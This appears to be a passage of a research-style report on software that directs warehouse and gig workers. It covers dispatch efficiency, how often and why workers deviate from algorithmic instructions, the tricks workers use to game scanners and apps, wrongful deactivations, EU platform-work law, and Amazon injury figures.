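| Less idle time | Yokohama drivers finding customers sooner | Not for one driver, but a gain for the whole city might |
| Less travel | A better order of stops for a UPS van | No, unless parcels also move between vans |
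| Less travel | Grouping warehouse orders | It depends on planning many orders together, even for one picker |
| Harder work | Pickers speeding up when a machine seems to assign their lists | No |
| Larger market | More Uber cars near each passenger | Yes, but better instructions don't create it |
| Lighter regulation | Picking up a passenger outside the home district | No |

A superhuman advisor could use the first four sources directly. It might also gain from a larger market if it directed workers who now belong to competing firms. But that gain would come from combining the fleets, and an ordinary dispatch program could capture much of it.

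It is difficult to tell how much of the gain comes from harder work, because time that looks idle in the data may be rest. In San Francisco, UberX drivers had a passenger for about nine more minutes of each working hour, on average, than taxi drivers. Without a passenger, a driver would have spent some of those minutes driving around and others sitting in a parked car. In the warehouse example, the picker who walks 40% less also makes 25% more picks an hour, which means more bending and reaching. None of these studies followed workers' health, so they could not detect any added strain.

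### What a better planner could still save

The least total driving time in the example is six minutes. The Hungarian method finds the best matching for any batch, given the weights, so a superhuman advisor could not improve that step. It could improve the weights by predicting traffic, cancellations and the next few requests more accurately. DiDi and Lyft gained about 1% this way, and a better forecaster would probably gain more, though it would still have to wait for people to request rides.

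UberX drivers had a passenger for only about half of their working time, but a planner could not come close to doubling the number of rides per driver unless riders waited longer or requested their trips differently. Quick pickups require some idle time. If a village has one taxi, requests come at random and jobs take 15 minutes on average, the simplest queueing model gives an average wait of 15 × u/(1 − u) minutes, where u is the share of time the taxi is busy. The wait is 15 minutes when the taxi is busy 50% of the time, and 135 minutes at 90%. A city fleet needs much less slack because another car is usually free, but its drivers also need time to reach each pickup.

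Returns don't always shrink with each new system, because a firm can be near the best result its method allows and still have a lot to gain from a better method. UPS estimates that the software it introduced from 2003, before ORION, was saving 85 million miles a year by 2011. ORION then saved about 100 million more. The earlier software mostly computerised UPS's existing method, in which drivers were expected to roughly follow a fixed base route and adjust it themselves. ORION calculated when it was worth departing from that route.

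ORION originally left the assignment of parcels to vans alone, because UPS feared that changing assignments and routes at once would disrupt its operations. Once planners had better estimates of each driver's workload, they began to divide the parcels better and redraw the base routes. These changes produced some of the later gains at UPS, and centres that had already adopted ORION continued to improve in their second year and beyond. UPS had split the problem into parts to make it manageable, but a more capable planning system could decide on vans, routes and loading together. It could also use GPS data and drivers' comments to make many of the corrections that staff spent six days per route making by hand.

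Removing work may save more. UPS vans used to call at every business customer each day, even those with nothing to send. According to FreightWaves, a trade publication, customers can now request a collection, so the driver stops only when parcels are ready. Removing ten stops from a route of 150 would cut stops by nearly 7%, which might save more of the driver's day than ORION did. In ride-hailing, persuading two people to share a car could raise the number of passengers per trip, which choosing a better driver cannot do. But both changes need customers' cooperation, so a planner that can only instruct drivers cannot make either change.

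## How often workers deviate from instructions, and what it costs

Better plans save time only if workers follow them, and how often they do varies widely. Packers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's instructions on about 6% of packages, while drivers at a soft-drinks firm departed from the planned order on about 75% of deliveries. These figures measure different things, and some of the deviations improved the work.

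### Packing boxes at Alibaba

The best evidence on how deviations affect performance comes from Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics division. For each order, software specified which box to use and the order in which to pack the items, to minimise empty space. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that workers deviated on 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, and that these deviations slowed packing.

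The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer knows something the software doesn't and finds a better solution. For example, she might see that a soft toy squashes into less space than its recorded size suggests. In a complexity deviation, the instruction would work, but she cannot or does not want to follow it exactly. For example, ten oddly shaped items may fit the small box in only one arrangement, and after two failed attempts she takes a bigger one.

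A packer who switches to a larger box halfway through wastes the time she spent on the small one. The researchers therefore trained a program to predict which orders packers would move to a larger box, and the new algorithm recommended a larger box for those orders from the start. They tested it for two weeks in 2018 on 782,360 packages and 757 workers, randomly assigning each order to the new algorithm or the original one.

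On the targeted packages, where the program predicted a switch, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, according to the published abstract of *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. A summary from Van Mieghem's business school gives 30.1% and 24.5%, almost the same reduction. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

The fall in packing time is more informative than the rise in adherence, because software can raise adherence by recommending what people would have done anyway, which is partly what happened here. If the whole time saving came from avoided switches, each switch must have added about 79% of the average packing time (0.045/0.057), nearly as much as packing the order again. But some of the saving probably came from packers who would have obeyed the original instruction, since a roomier box is easier to fill.

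Across the whole warehouse the gain was much smaller. If workers deviated on 5.8% of all packages and 29.5% of the targeted ones, the targeted packages made up at most a fifth of the total. Saving 4.5% on a fifth of packages cuts total packing time by about 0.9%, or somewhat more if the targeted packages take longer than average to pack. That is close to what DiDi and Lyft gained from better matching. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, estimates that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year. Alibaba may spend more on boxes, but it saves more than that by avoiding delays.

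### Delivery routes

Couriers have more freedom than packers because they usually decide which parcel to take out of the van next. Dieter, Caron and Schryen's *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing* cites a study by Li and Phillips in which drivers for a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States deviated from the planned tour in three out of four deliveries.

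A measured adherence rate depends heavily on how one counts deviations. Suppose a driver with ten planned stops goes to the last one first, then visits the others in the planned order. Every stop now has a different position in the sequence, so adherence is zero if one compares positions. But if the software replans after each stop and still recommends the original order for the other nine, the driver has ignored only one instruction in ten.

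Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, counted how often couriers departed from a calculated quickest route, using Cainiao's records of about 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai over six months. They trained a model to predict how long each leg would take, then calculated the quickest order for the remaining stops (a version of the travelling salesman problem). After each delivery, they compared the courier's next stop with the calculated one and solved the problem again from the new location. They analysed only the 54,390 routes with fewer than 20 stops because exact solutions took too long for longer routes.

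Couriers went to the calculated next stop 47% of the time. The share was 65% when two packages were left (a random choice would match half the time) and below 30% when 14 or more were left. The predicted travel time of the routes couriers chose was on average 91% above the calculated optimum. The median was 54% above it, as a few extremely long routes raised the average.

Couriers mostly preferred nearby stops. Suppose a courier has stops 2 km to the east, 3 km to the west and 8 km to the east. If she always goes to the nearest remaining stop, she travels 2 km east, then 5 km west, then 11 km east, a total of 18 km. If she starts with the western stop, the total is 14 km. In the Shanghai data, this preference was stronger in the evening rush hour and when many packages were left, which is also when the best route is hardest to work out.

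The study is weak evidence on adherence because Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul calculated the optimum themselves and did not know what guidance the couriers saw. A courier could have followed her app at every stop and still counted as deviating if the app calculated routes differently. The 47% is therefore the rate at which couriers matched a later calculation, which may be very different from the rate at which they followed instructions.

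The calculation also left out much that a courier has to consider, such as when a customer will be in. It probably makes the optimum look faster than it was, because a program that searches for the lowest predicted time will tend to choose legs whose times the model has underestimated. The model underestimated most of the routes the couriers drove. Only 17% were as quick as predicted, and the median route took 51% longer. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take these overruns as a sign that couriers did not have better information about traffic, since avoiding a jam should have made them faster than predicted. That is reasonable for traffic, but couriers may still have known useful things about customers or parking.

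Closing the whole median gap would cut the Shanghai couriers' travel time by 35% (1 − 1/1.54). UPS's ORION saved the equivalent of at most about 6% of a driver's day. The two companies differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a good part of the Shanghai gap is an artefact of the calculation.

### Experienced workers who choose for themselves

*Learning on the Go* (Jiang and Sinchaisri, 2025) analysed 1.2 million orders that 5,292 gig workers in New York completed for a retail delivery platform in a year. The workers shopped for the items in a store and drove them to the customer. The app listed every available order in a worker's area and tagged some as recommended, based on factors such as her location, past performance and customer ratings. The researchers could see which orders were tagged. Workers could take any order on the list, so ignoring a recommendation broke no rule.

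Newcomers relied heavily on the recommendations, while experienced workers increasingly chose other orders. Workers at every level of experience preferred stores they already knew, and top performers had the strongest preference. This made sense because new workers picked items faster and delivered on time more often as they gained experience with a particular store. A recommended order from an unfamiliar store can therefore take longer, even if the store is closer.

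Workers deviated more and performed better with experience, but that doesn't show that deviating improved their performance. People who do badly tend to leave, and half of the workers completed 28 orders or fewer in the year. Those who stayed may also have wanted something other than speed, such as less stress or better pay for the effort. Jiang and Sinchaisri did not study these other goals.

Some of the platform's suggestions may have been too hard for beginners. The platform combined about 60% of orders into pairs for a single trip, and the on-time delivery rate dipped around when newcomers began to see these pairs. The dip could also reflect which workers stayed and which left. If the pairs caused the dip, an instruction that saves time for an experienced worker can slow down a new one, so the best advice changes as a worker learns.

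Experience doesn't always lower adherence. In Shanghai, couriers with more days on the job were slightly more likely to choose the calculated stop, and the best taxi drivers in Yokohama took the suggested routes about as often as the weaker ones. The New York workers may have behaved differently because they were choosing which jobs to accept, where their interests and the platform's can differ, while a courier who has already loaded the parcels mostly wants to finish sooner.

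### When deviation helps and when it harms

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also review research on other kinds of work. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants in the car industry reduced profits when they overrode data-driven decisions. In a field experiment by Kawaguchi (2021), workers who choose products for vending machines often ignored the software's recommendations, and doing so did not worsen their results. They followed the advice more often when the algorithm took their own beliefs into account.

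Ibanez and colleagues (2018) found that radiologists given a prescribed order for reading cases tended to take quick cases first and group similar ones together. This made the work mentally easier but lowered their productivity. The more experienced radiologists deviated more but were still more productive than their colleagues, perhaps because their skill made up for the lost time.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

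| Work | What people did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Packing at Alibaba | Deviated on 5.8% of packages | Slower packing overall, though some workers found better solutions |
| Soft-drinks deliveries | Departed from the planned tour in about 75% of deliveries | Unknown |
| Parcels in Shanghai | Differed from the calculated next stop 53% of the time | Probably harmful, by an uncertain amount |
| Gig deliveries in New York | Deviated more with experience | Unknown |
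| Car-industry retail | Overrode data-driven decisions | Lower profits |
| Vending machines | Often ignored product recommendations | No loss of performance |
| Radiology | Took quick and similar cases first | Lower productivity |
| Bail decisions | Overrode the algorithm's recommendation | Worse decisions by 90% of the judges |

Deviation did harm more often than good in this list, but that doesn't mean firms should forbid it. Some deviations can be useful even when deviation is harmful on average, as in packing. High adherence is also unnecessary where people can easily ignore bad suggestions. The customer-support agents became more productive while ignoring most of the assistant's suggestions.

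In July 2026 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents about software that decides how many people each area of a warehouse needs and recommends moving workers between areas. Managers kept overriding it. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* recounts their complaints that it took workers away when package numbers dipped, even though they could rise again within minutes. One manager doubted that it accounted for how much better a large, strong worker would be at chasing packages than a small woman of 67.

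In its documents, Amazon blamed the managers' discretion. One document described good recommendations as necessary but not sufficient, because overrides and old habits weaken even the best model, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. The company planned to move towards enforcing the recommendations during 2026. Some managers also had more people than they needed and edited time records to hide it, so soft information doesn't explain every override. Amazon's spokesperson rejected the premise of the report and described the software as a pilot at a few American sites, where managers still make the final decisions.

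According to one of the documents, nobody can really measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly right, because if managers override the advice they consider worst, the advice they accept will look better than the advice as a whole. But Amazon could enforce the recommendations on a random sample of shifts and let managers override them on the rest. Comparing the two groups would also show how much the overrides save, which Amazon couldn't measure if it enforced every recommendation.

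### Instructions that people will carry out

The packing experiment suggests that software could predict how a worker will respond and choose its instructions accordingly, rather than enforcing them or leaving her alone. The best instruction would be the one with the best expected result, counting both what happens if she follows it and what happens if she doesn't.

Suppose a small box saves 10 cents compared with a large one, but a packer who tries it and gives up wastes time worth 15 cents and then uses the large box anyway. If p is the probability that she gives up, recommending the small box gains

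10(1 − p) − 15p

cents on average. This is positive only if p is below 40%. Above that, the software should recommend the large box, even though the items would fit in the small one.

Deviation matters in another way when instructions depend on one another. A plan might tell a courier first to drive past a nearby customer to a distant one, then to return by a particular route. She saves ten minutes if she follows both instructions, but loses ten if she follows only the first. If she ignores the first, she saves and loses no time. A simpler plan has one instruction and saves four minutes.

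The first plan is better if she follows every instruction. But if she has an independent 60% chance of following each one, the first plan saves only 1.2 minutes on average (0.36 × 10 − 0.24 × 10), while the simpler plan saves 2.4. The first plan is better only when that probability is above 70%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study this problem in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022). They find that it disappears when a person follows either the whole plan or none of it, because she never gets stuck partway through. In the example, a courier who accepts the entire first plan 60% of the time saves six minutes on average, and the ideal plan is also the best advice. An advisor might therefore gain a good deal by getting people to commit to a complete plan before they start.

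Dieter and colleagues apply the idea to delivery tours. Their method uses records of past tours to predict the tour a driver would choose, then looks for the cheapest tour that differs from the prediction by no more than a set limit. A planner can tighten the limit to make the tour more familiar or relax it to make it cheaper. UPS's limit on reordering a driver's usual stops works similarly.

Dieter and colleagues assume that habits shared by many drivers reflect knowledge of local conditions, while personal preferences differ and largely cancel out. The Shanghai results cast doubt on this, because if nearly all couriers prefer the nearest stop, a model trained on their routes will learn that preference along with whatever they know about parking, and the software's advice will repeat the mistake. The researchers tested their method on Amazon's historical delivery data, and they acknowledge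 that they are still assuming drivers would be more likely to accept its routes.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest showing couriers only the best next stop and one or two alternatives, and hiding the rest. This would rule out the worst choices and leave couriers some control. They cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it slightly. Nobody has tested the proposal on couriers, and it would prevent them from choosing a hidden stop when they had a good reason to.

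### The price of planning for deviation

On paper, adjusting a plan to suit its workers can't improve it, because the adjustment rules out some of the software's options. In the box example, suppose half of the packers would give up on the small box. The software then recommends the large box to everyone, which wastes 10 cents on each package packed by the half who would have managed with the small one.

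An advisor could reduce this waste by predicting which packers will give up. If it predicted perfectly and recommended the small box only to the others, it would save an average of 5 cents per package. It might learn each packer's habits, or detect when a packer slows down at the end of a shift. A more capable advisor could also find an arrangement that is easier to follow, or project it onto the bench, so that fewer packers give up. The saving could then approach 10 cents per package, minus the cost of any extra time the tighter packing takes.

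When a worker deviates because she has better information, the original plan was not the best one, so taking her knowledge into account does not make the plan less optimal. Whether the software could gain that knowledge just by being more intelligent depends on why it lacks it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, 2022) describes three cases in which people can improve an algorithm's decisions even when it has plenty of data: the algorithm lacks knowledge of the field, such as how competitors behave, it uses the wrong model, or its data is contaminated.

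A superhuman advisor should be much better at choosing a model, and it would probably know more about most fields than the workers do. It could detect some bad data because they contradict other records. But if a customer's file has never mentioned that his gate is locked until ten, the advisor can't discover this by reasoning alone. It would have to see the gate, ask the driver, or infer from several drivers' detours that something is wrong there. An advisor that forbade deviations would lose this information.

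Greater intelligence helps less with conflicts of interest. The packer does the fiddly work of filling the small box, while the firm keeps the 10 cents saved. An advisor could predict that she will refuse, but to change her mind it would have to make the job easier, pay her part of the saving or rely on the firm's authority. A very good plan may also seem stranger to the people carrying it out, especially if it coordinates thousands of them and gives some longer trips to benefit others. A good record might persuade workers to follow instructions they don't understand, but that trust could be fragile. In other experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

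A fast planner can also recover after a deviation. In the Shanghai calculation, the program worked out a new best route each time a courier went somewhere unexpected, so one odd choice did not ruin the rest of the day. An advisor directing a workforce could likewise replan for everyone affected. How much this helps depends on whether the work can be undone. A courier can return to a customer she skipped, but a builder who pours the concrete before laying the pipes has to break it up, however quickly the advisor produces a new plan.

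## Fieldwork on resistance, gaming and collective action

Some workers deviate from instructions with no intent to deceive, such as a packer who takes a bigger box because the small one is awkward. Others do it deliberately to protect their pay, rest or record, in ways that leave the data looking normal. For example, a picker who prints the barcodes and scans them all in one spot can appear in the log as a fast worker. Researchers learned about such methods by interviewing workers, reading their forums and sometimes doing the job themselves.

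Fieldwork of this kind can show what people do and why, but not how many of them do it. Cheon and Erickson found their interviewees in online communities where Amazon workers swap advice, so they probably know more ways around the system than the average picker. The researchers also suspect that the interviewees kept some methods to themselves.

### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

The workers use "tricks" to mean ways of raising their rate or stretching their breaks. One picker told Cheon and Erickson that when the items on a pick path are too far apart, pickers log out of the scanner and wait about five minutes until the software gives the path to somebody else. They then log back in and will probably get a better one.

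Suppose a spread-out path takes 40 minutes and a compact one with the same number of items takes 24. A picker who waits five minutes to get the compact path raises her rate, but a colleague still has to spend 40 minutes on the path she avoided. The warehouse loses the five minutes she spent waiting.

Some tricks do save work. A worker shelving ten copies of a book is supposed to scan a copy, shelve it, scan the shelf and repeat this for each copy. One man scanned a single copy and the shelf ten times, then shelved the pile at once. This lowered his average time per item and presumably got the books onto the shelf sooner. But if he scans ten times and has only nine books, the inventory will list a copy that doesn't exist, and a picker will later waste time looking for it.

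Another worker used a printer on her cart to print the barcodes for the items and their locations, then scanned them where she stood. Workers call this virtual picking. She said that without such tricks pickers kept making the same trips back and forth just because the computer told them to. If she is right, the trick reveals a flaw in the instructions. It also removes a check, because scanning a shelf's barcode no longer proves that anyone went there.

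Workers have other tricks for getting a rest. According to one picker, time spent on the scanner's menu screen didn't count towards the gap since the last scan, so people opened the menu before going to the bathroom. Another worker would ask a friend at the next station to stow one item for him every few minutes, which stopped the system from recording time off task. Workstations had no chairs, so people sat on boxes or cases of water.

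Some of these tactics fail. Managers have learned to look for headphones under hats and for people hiding in the restroom, and one interviewee had friends who lost their jobs for sitting in the break room while clocked in.

### Why a game can keep people working

To explain why workers put so much ingenuity into this, Cheon and Erickson borrow the idea of a "work game" from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he described a factory that paid workers a bonus for exceeding a quota. The workers improvised tools and sped up their machines to beat the quota, which they called "making out". Burawoy worked there too and was surprised by how absorbed he became. Nobody forced him to work that hard, and he didn't think the extra money explained it.

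The game made dull work bearable and gave the workers some control over it. But playing meant trying to beat the quota, so the game also raised the firm's output.

With most of their tricks, Amazon workers take back some control over their work while still meeting the company's targets. For example, a picker may collect chocolate bars first and leave the popcorn machines for later so that she can reach the rate Amazon set. Cheon and Erickson call this active consenting resistance. They call it passive when a picker breaks a rule by sitting on a box but keeps up the rate. They use "non-consenting" only for people who avoid the work altogether, for example by using a fake location to clock in from somewhere else. They think Amazon is unlikely to stop most of the tricks, because the tricks largely serve its interest in high rates.

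A high rate doesn't necessarily mean high output, though, because somebody still has to move the popcorn machines. Nobody compared the warehouse's output with and without the tricks. The study convincingly explains why people keep going under a system they dislike, but it doesn't show that the games make the warehouse more productive.

Burawoy's factory also offered a bonus for winning, while the Amazon workers mostly talked about avoiding trouble. One said that 99.6% of the target rate still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. He also said that a 15-minute break counted against the rate, so people had to make up for it. Two such breaks in a ten-hour shift would mean working about 5% faster for the rest of the day (10/9.5 ≈ 1.05). A small trick can therefore decide whether a worker gets a warning.

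The tricks also spoil the data that a better planner would need. Software that learns task times from scans would estimate that people can shelve a book in a second or two. A superhuman advisor might infer this is physically impossible, but it would still need a camera or a truthful worker to find out how long the job really takes.

### Resistance before, during and after the job

Ride-hailing drivers have no supervisor nearby, so platforms rely on customers' ratings to control them. Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, compared a ride-hailing platform with one for skilled freelancers such as programmers and designers. One researcher drove for the ride-hailing platform, the other worked and hired on the freelance platform, and together they conducted more than 180 interviews. They found that workers have the most room to resist before a job starts, less while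 it is under way and least once it is over, because the customer's power over them grows at each stage.

Before a trip, drivers phoned passengers and pretended to check their names. They wanted to learn the destination, which the app hid, or to find out whether the passenger was in a bad mood. Only a driver's own cancellations counted against him, so some drivers waiting at airports made up a story to win sympathy and asked the passenger to cancel. They kept their place at the front of the queue and repeated this until they got a trip they liked.

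A driver who expected a bad rating might cancel the trip just before the destination so that the passenger couldn't rate him. He lost part of the fare, and the platform's insurance didn't cover the rest of the trip. Freelancers asked satisfied clients to close a contract halfway through and open a new one, so that a single project earned several perfect ratings.

Afterwards, drivers had few options left. Some gave the passenger a low rating first, hoping that the company would discount both ratings. Others filed a dispute, though they didn't expect to win.

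The ride-hailing platform averaged a driver's last 500 ratings. A one-star rating in an otherwise perfect record would lower the average by only 0.008 (4/500), so drivers who turned down fares to avoid one were probably giving up too much. But their caution was understandable, because they couldn't see how the company used ratings, and a serious complaint could get them blocked immediately.

Resistance harms dispatch most when it happens before the trip. In the earlier example with two drivers and two riders, the whole saving disappears if the driver with the slightly longer pickup persuades his rider to cancel.

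### Gaming the apps

Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson studied how Uber drivers cope with software whose workings they can't see. As Cheon and Erickson recount, the drivers made up stories about how it worked and exploited its loopholes. In the best-known example, drivers log off together so that there are too few of them for the number of requests, wait for fares to rise, and log back on.

A driver who makes $30 an hour gives up $5 by waiting ten minutes. If a $20 fare then rises by half and she keeps the increase, she gains $10. The plan needs enough drivers to join in, and each is tempted to stay online and take the trips the others are refusing. Uber said in 2017 that it didn't allow the practice, that few drivers did it and that it had technical safeguards.

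Cameron and Rahman collect several other cases from earlier research, and Cheon and Erickson's interviews add the fake location:

| What workers did | Rule it exploited | Gain to the worker | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged off together | Fares rise when drivers are scarce | Higher fares | Passengers |
| Hung phones in trees near Amazon's delivery stations | Nearer drivers get offers first | More offers | Other drivers |
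| Used bots on delivery apps | The app accepts responses from a program | Better-paid jobs | Other drivers |
| Parked where requests were unlikely | Hourly guarantees for drivers who stay available | Pay without driving | The platform |
| Paid friends to request rides | Any accepted ride raises the acceptance rate | A better record | The platform's data |
| Faked their location to clock in | The app trusts the phone's position | Pay while absent | Amazon |

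In most of these cases the worker's gain comes from somebody else and adds nothing to output. In the case of the ten books, by contrast, the worker had found a faster method.

Firms' responses are often weak. The ride-hailing platform prohibited drivers from asking passengers to cancel, but Cameron and Rahman saw no sign that it monitored drivers' conversations with passengers. A firm can also change the rule that workers are exploiting. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), the grocery delivery company Instacart used to offer jobs to its highest-rated shoppers first, so a couple of low ratings could cost a shopper hundreds of dollars. In May 2022 it began giving priority to all shoppers rated 4.7 or above, which gave those well above that level much less reason to fight over a single rating. Two months later, Instacart gave first priority to those who also completed the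 most deliveries, so shoppers had a new reason to increase their delivery count.

A more capable system could close many of the technical loopholes. It could detect a phone left hanging in a tree all morning because the phone doesn't move as a driver's would, and a sudden wave of log-offs is easy to spot. But drivers who log off together aren't disobeying an instruction, since they are free to stop work whenever they like. The platform could detect what they are doing but could prevent it only by changing how it pays them.

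### Losing the job by mistake

Mistakes by the system give workers another reason to resist it. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023. Forty said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of them said the company had eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch treats this as evidence of a high error rate.

The organisation acknowledges that the sample was not random, and even a random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The figure also counts people who had been cleared rather than decisions that were wrong. Workers who never got their accounts back may have left platform work and missed the survey, and others may have been wrongly removed but never cleared. The figure therefore doesn't show that half of all deactivations are mistakes. Still, roughly one in seven of the 127 people surveyed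 had lost access and then been cleared, which is enough to make the others nervous. Half of all respondents said they were fearful or very fearful of deactivation.

Shipt told Sandra C., who delivered groceries for the company, by email that more than 10% of her deliveries were late. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. Shipt demanded that she take an online course, and she took it because that seemed easier than appealing. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing the course, and she had to take it twice more before the company let her back in six days later. She estimated that she lost hundreds of dollars. Another worker, Lucy M., proved with photographs and location data that she had made a delivery her platform said was missing. The platform took a week to reinstate her, and she fell behind on her rent.

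Both women had evidence but found it hard to get anyone to look at it. A third of the deactivated workers in the survey had received no explanation, and more than a third couldn't work out how to appeal. One driver told Cameron and Rahman that in a restaurant you can talk to an unhappy customer and fix the problem, but here there was only a machine.

WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* describes an Uber Eats courier whose appeal took several months, although an Uber spokesperson said that the company resolves 99% of appeals within three days. Both can be true, because 1% of a large number of appeals is still a lot of people. "Resolved" also includes appeals that the company rejects.

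WageIndicator also cites a 2023 survey of 900 drivers in which 40% said they had lost access within the past year. In a survey by the advocacy group ACRE, reported by Futurism, 85% of deactivations came without warning, 15% of drivers got no reason, and customer complaints were the leading cause. Surveys like these may attract people with a grievance, but the last finding means that many deactivations start with a passenger's claim rather than a miscalculation. Some passengers invent misconduct to get a refund. Drivers have bought dashboard cameras to defend themselves, and one avoided deactivation by offering the company his footage.

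A superhuman advisor should prevent many of these errors. It could compare a complaint with the driver's route and video within seconds, and it wouldn't count one late delivery in 60 as 10%. But it might get some cases wrong for reasons a worker couldn't follow, and the worker would then need someone with the authority to overrule it. Call-centre workers who handle appeals today often lack that authority.

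### From individual tricks to strikes and law

Cheon and Erickson found hardly any collective action among the Amazon workers. People worked alone at their stations, the pace left little time to talk, and Amazon closely watched attempts to organise. *You Can't Pick Up a Phone and Talk To Someone*, a study of Uber drivers in Australia, argues that organised dissent is so rare on such platforms partly because of management by algorithm. The appeal of being one's own boss may also play a part. Cameron, Conzon and Lam (2025), in *Selling the self*, argue that stories of self-empowerment and entrepreneurship keep drawing people to platforms despite the hardship many of them describe.

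Still, workers who share tricks on forums also discover that others have the same complaints. Craig Gent's research on a food distribution centre, which Cheon and Erickson discuss, describes a small group of workers who understood the system well enough to slow down together. Drivers who log off at the same moment are also acting together, and they could easily go on to strike with demands.

A movement of food couriers in Spain won a Supreme Court ruling in 2020 that couriers were employees. In 2021 the government passed the Rider Law, which confirmed this and required some transparency about algorithms. EUobserver reports that some companies changed their practices, but that Glovo, the largest, continued to use self-employed riders despite the ruling and the law.

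The European Union adopted similar rules for all its members in the 2024 Platform Work Directive. Software may still offer a courier a job or suggest a route, but the directive limits the consequences of her response. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) explains that the directive bans dismissal by algorithm and requires companies to consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change such systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers also gain the right to contest automated decisions and to have a person review the important ones.

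Some of the limits would restrict the information available to an advisor. Platforms may not track people off duty, monitor their private conversations or process data about their emotional or psychological state. An advisor could still detect that a courier was slowing down, but it might not be allowed to infer from her voice that she was upset.

The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A company can still tell couriers exactly what to do, but it may then have to give them holiday pay and social security.

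All of this depends on national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, as the Hungarian news site 444.hu reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. The rules apply only to platforms, which Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* defines as services that organise work at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app. They would generally not cover a picker employed directly by a warehouse.

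The United States has no equivalent. Platform workers there are mostly independent contractors, who lack employees' right to bargain collectively. When Human Rights Watch published *The Gig Trap* in May 2025, a bill to change this had stalled in Congress. Congress had also not passed the No Robot Bosses Act, which would add safeguards against automated employment decisions. Some cities have acted on their own, including Seattle, which has required platforms to give workers notice and a human review of deactivations since January 2025.

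### The machine, the employer's aims and the terms

The warehouses and the apps keep running despite these tricks, so the tricks don't show that people won't put up with direction by software. The gains that Lyft and DiDi measured came from drivers who were free to game the system throughout. Those figures already include the losses from resistance, and subtracting them again would count them twice. But a working system doesn't prove that people accept it, because many of them need the money, and those who can't stand it may have left before a researcher arrived.

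Few complaints are about taking instructions from a machine as such, and the Alibaba pickers thought a machine distributed their work more fairly than a person. Amazon workers objected when the scanner logged them out or the rate didn't account for an item's weight, but a better system could correct these faults. Several of them were more worried about managers. One said that when somebody used the tracking to give a worker a hard time, the problem wasn't necessarily the technology. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees mostly said they wanted to be treated as people rather than numbers.

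The employer's aims cause more conflict. Amazon wants a higher rate and its workers want to get through the shift, so workers who find a faster method may only get a higher target. An advisor would avoid much of this conflict if the workers shared its goal. People building a flood barrier for their own town, for example, would have a reason to report a shortcut instead of hiding it.

Even then, somebody would have to take the spread-out path. If the advisor judged people by speed without allowing for differences between paths, they would have the same reason to avoid the bad ones, however much they wanted the barrier. The advisor could address this by sharing out the bad paths or giving extra credit for them. All-day monitoring would be harder to fix, because the advisor needs the data to plan.

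Strikes and laws have mostly been about employment status, pay and protection against arbitrary dismissal. Platform workers told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Better instructions might shorten the wait, but they wouldn't determine whether workers are paid for it. An advisor that directed workers would face such disputes over terms set by their employer, unless it could also influence the contracts.

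An advisor that no employer controlled would face fewer of these objections. But the fieldwork can't show whether people would follow it more closely, because almost everyone the researchers studied worked for pay under a company's rules.

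## Surveys and records of injury, burnout and turnover

Amazon workers who open a scanner menu to gain a few minutes' rest may be protecting themselves from back injuries as well as protecting their work records. Injury logs and surveys cover longer periods than most trials, so they can show strain that a short trial misses. In these sources, workers whom software directs closely have more strain of several kinds, but it is less clear how much of it comes from the instructions themselves. At the rates firms record, injuries offset only a small part of the extra output, so the workers bear most of the harm.

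### Injury rates at Amazon

Much of the public evidence comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), the report of an 18-month Senate investigation of Amazon's American warehouses. The majority staff of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee wrote it under Senator Bernie Sanders. They interviewed 135 workers, most of whom had come forward themselves, and analysed the injury records that employers file with OSHA, the federal safety regulator.

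Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. In each of the past seven years, its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The first gap is smaller because the industry average includes Amazon, which employs a large share of American warehouse workers.

Amazon replied that its US rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and that its rate of injuries that caused at least one missed day of work fell by 75%. Its deliveries became faster over the same period, which the company attributed to storing products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. It also prefers to compare its large warehouses with other employers' warehouses that have more than 1,000 workers, because the buildings in this comparison average 1,400 workers.

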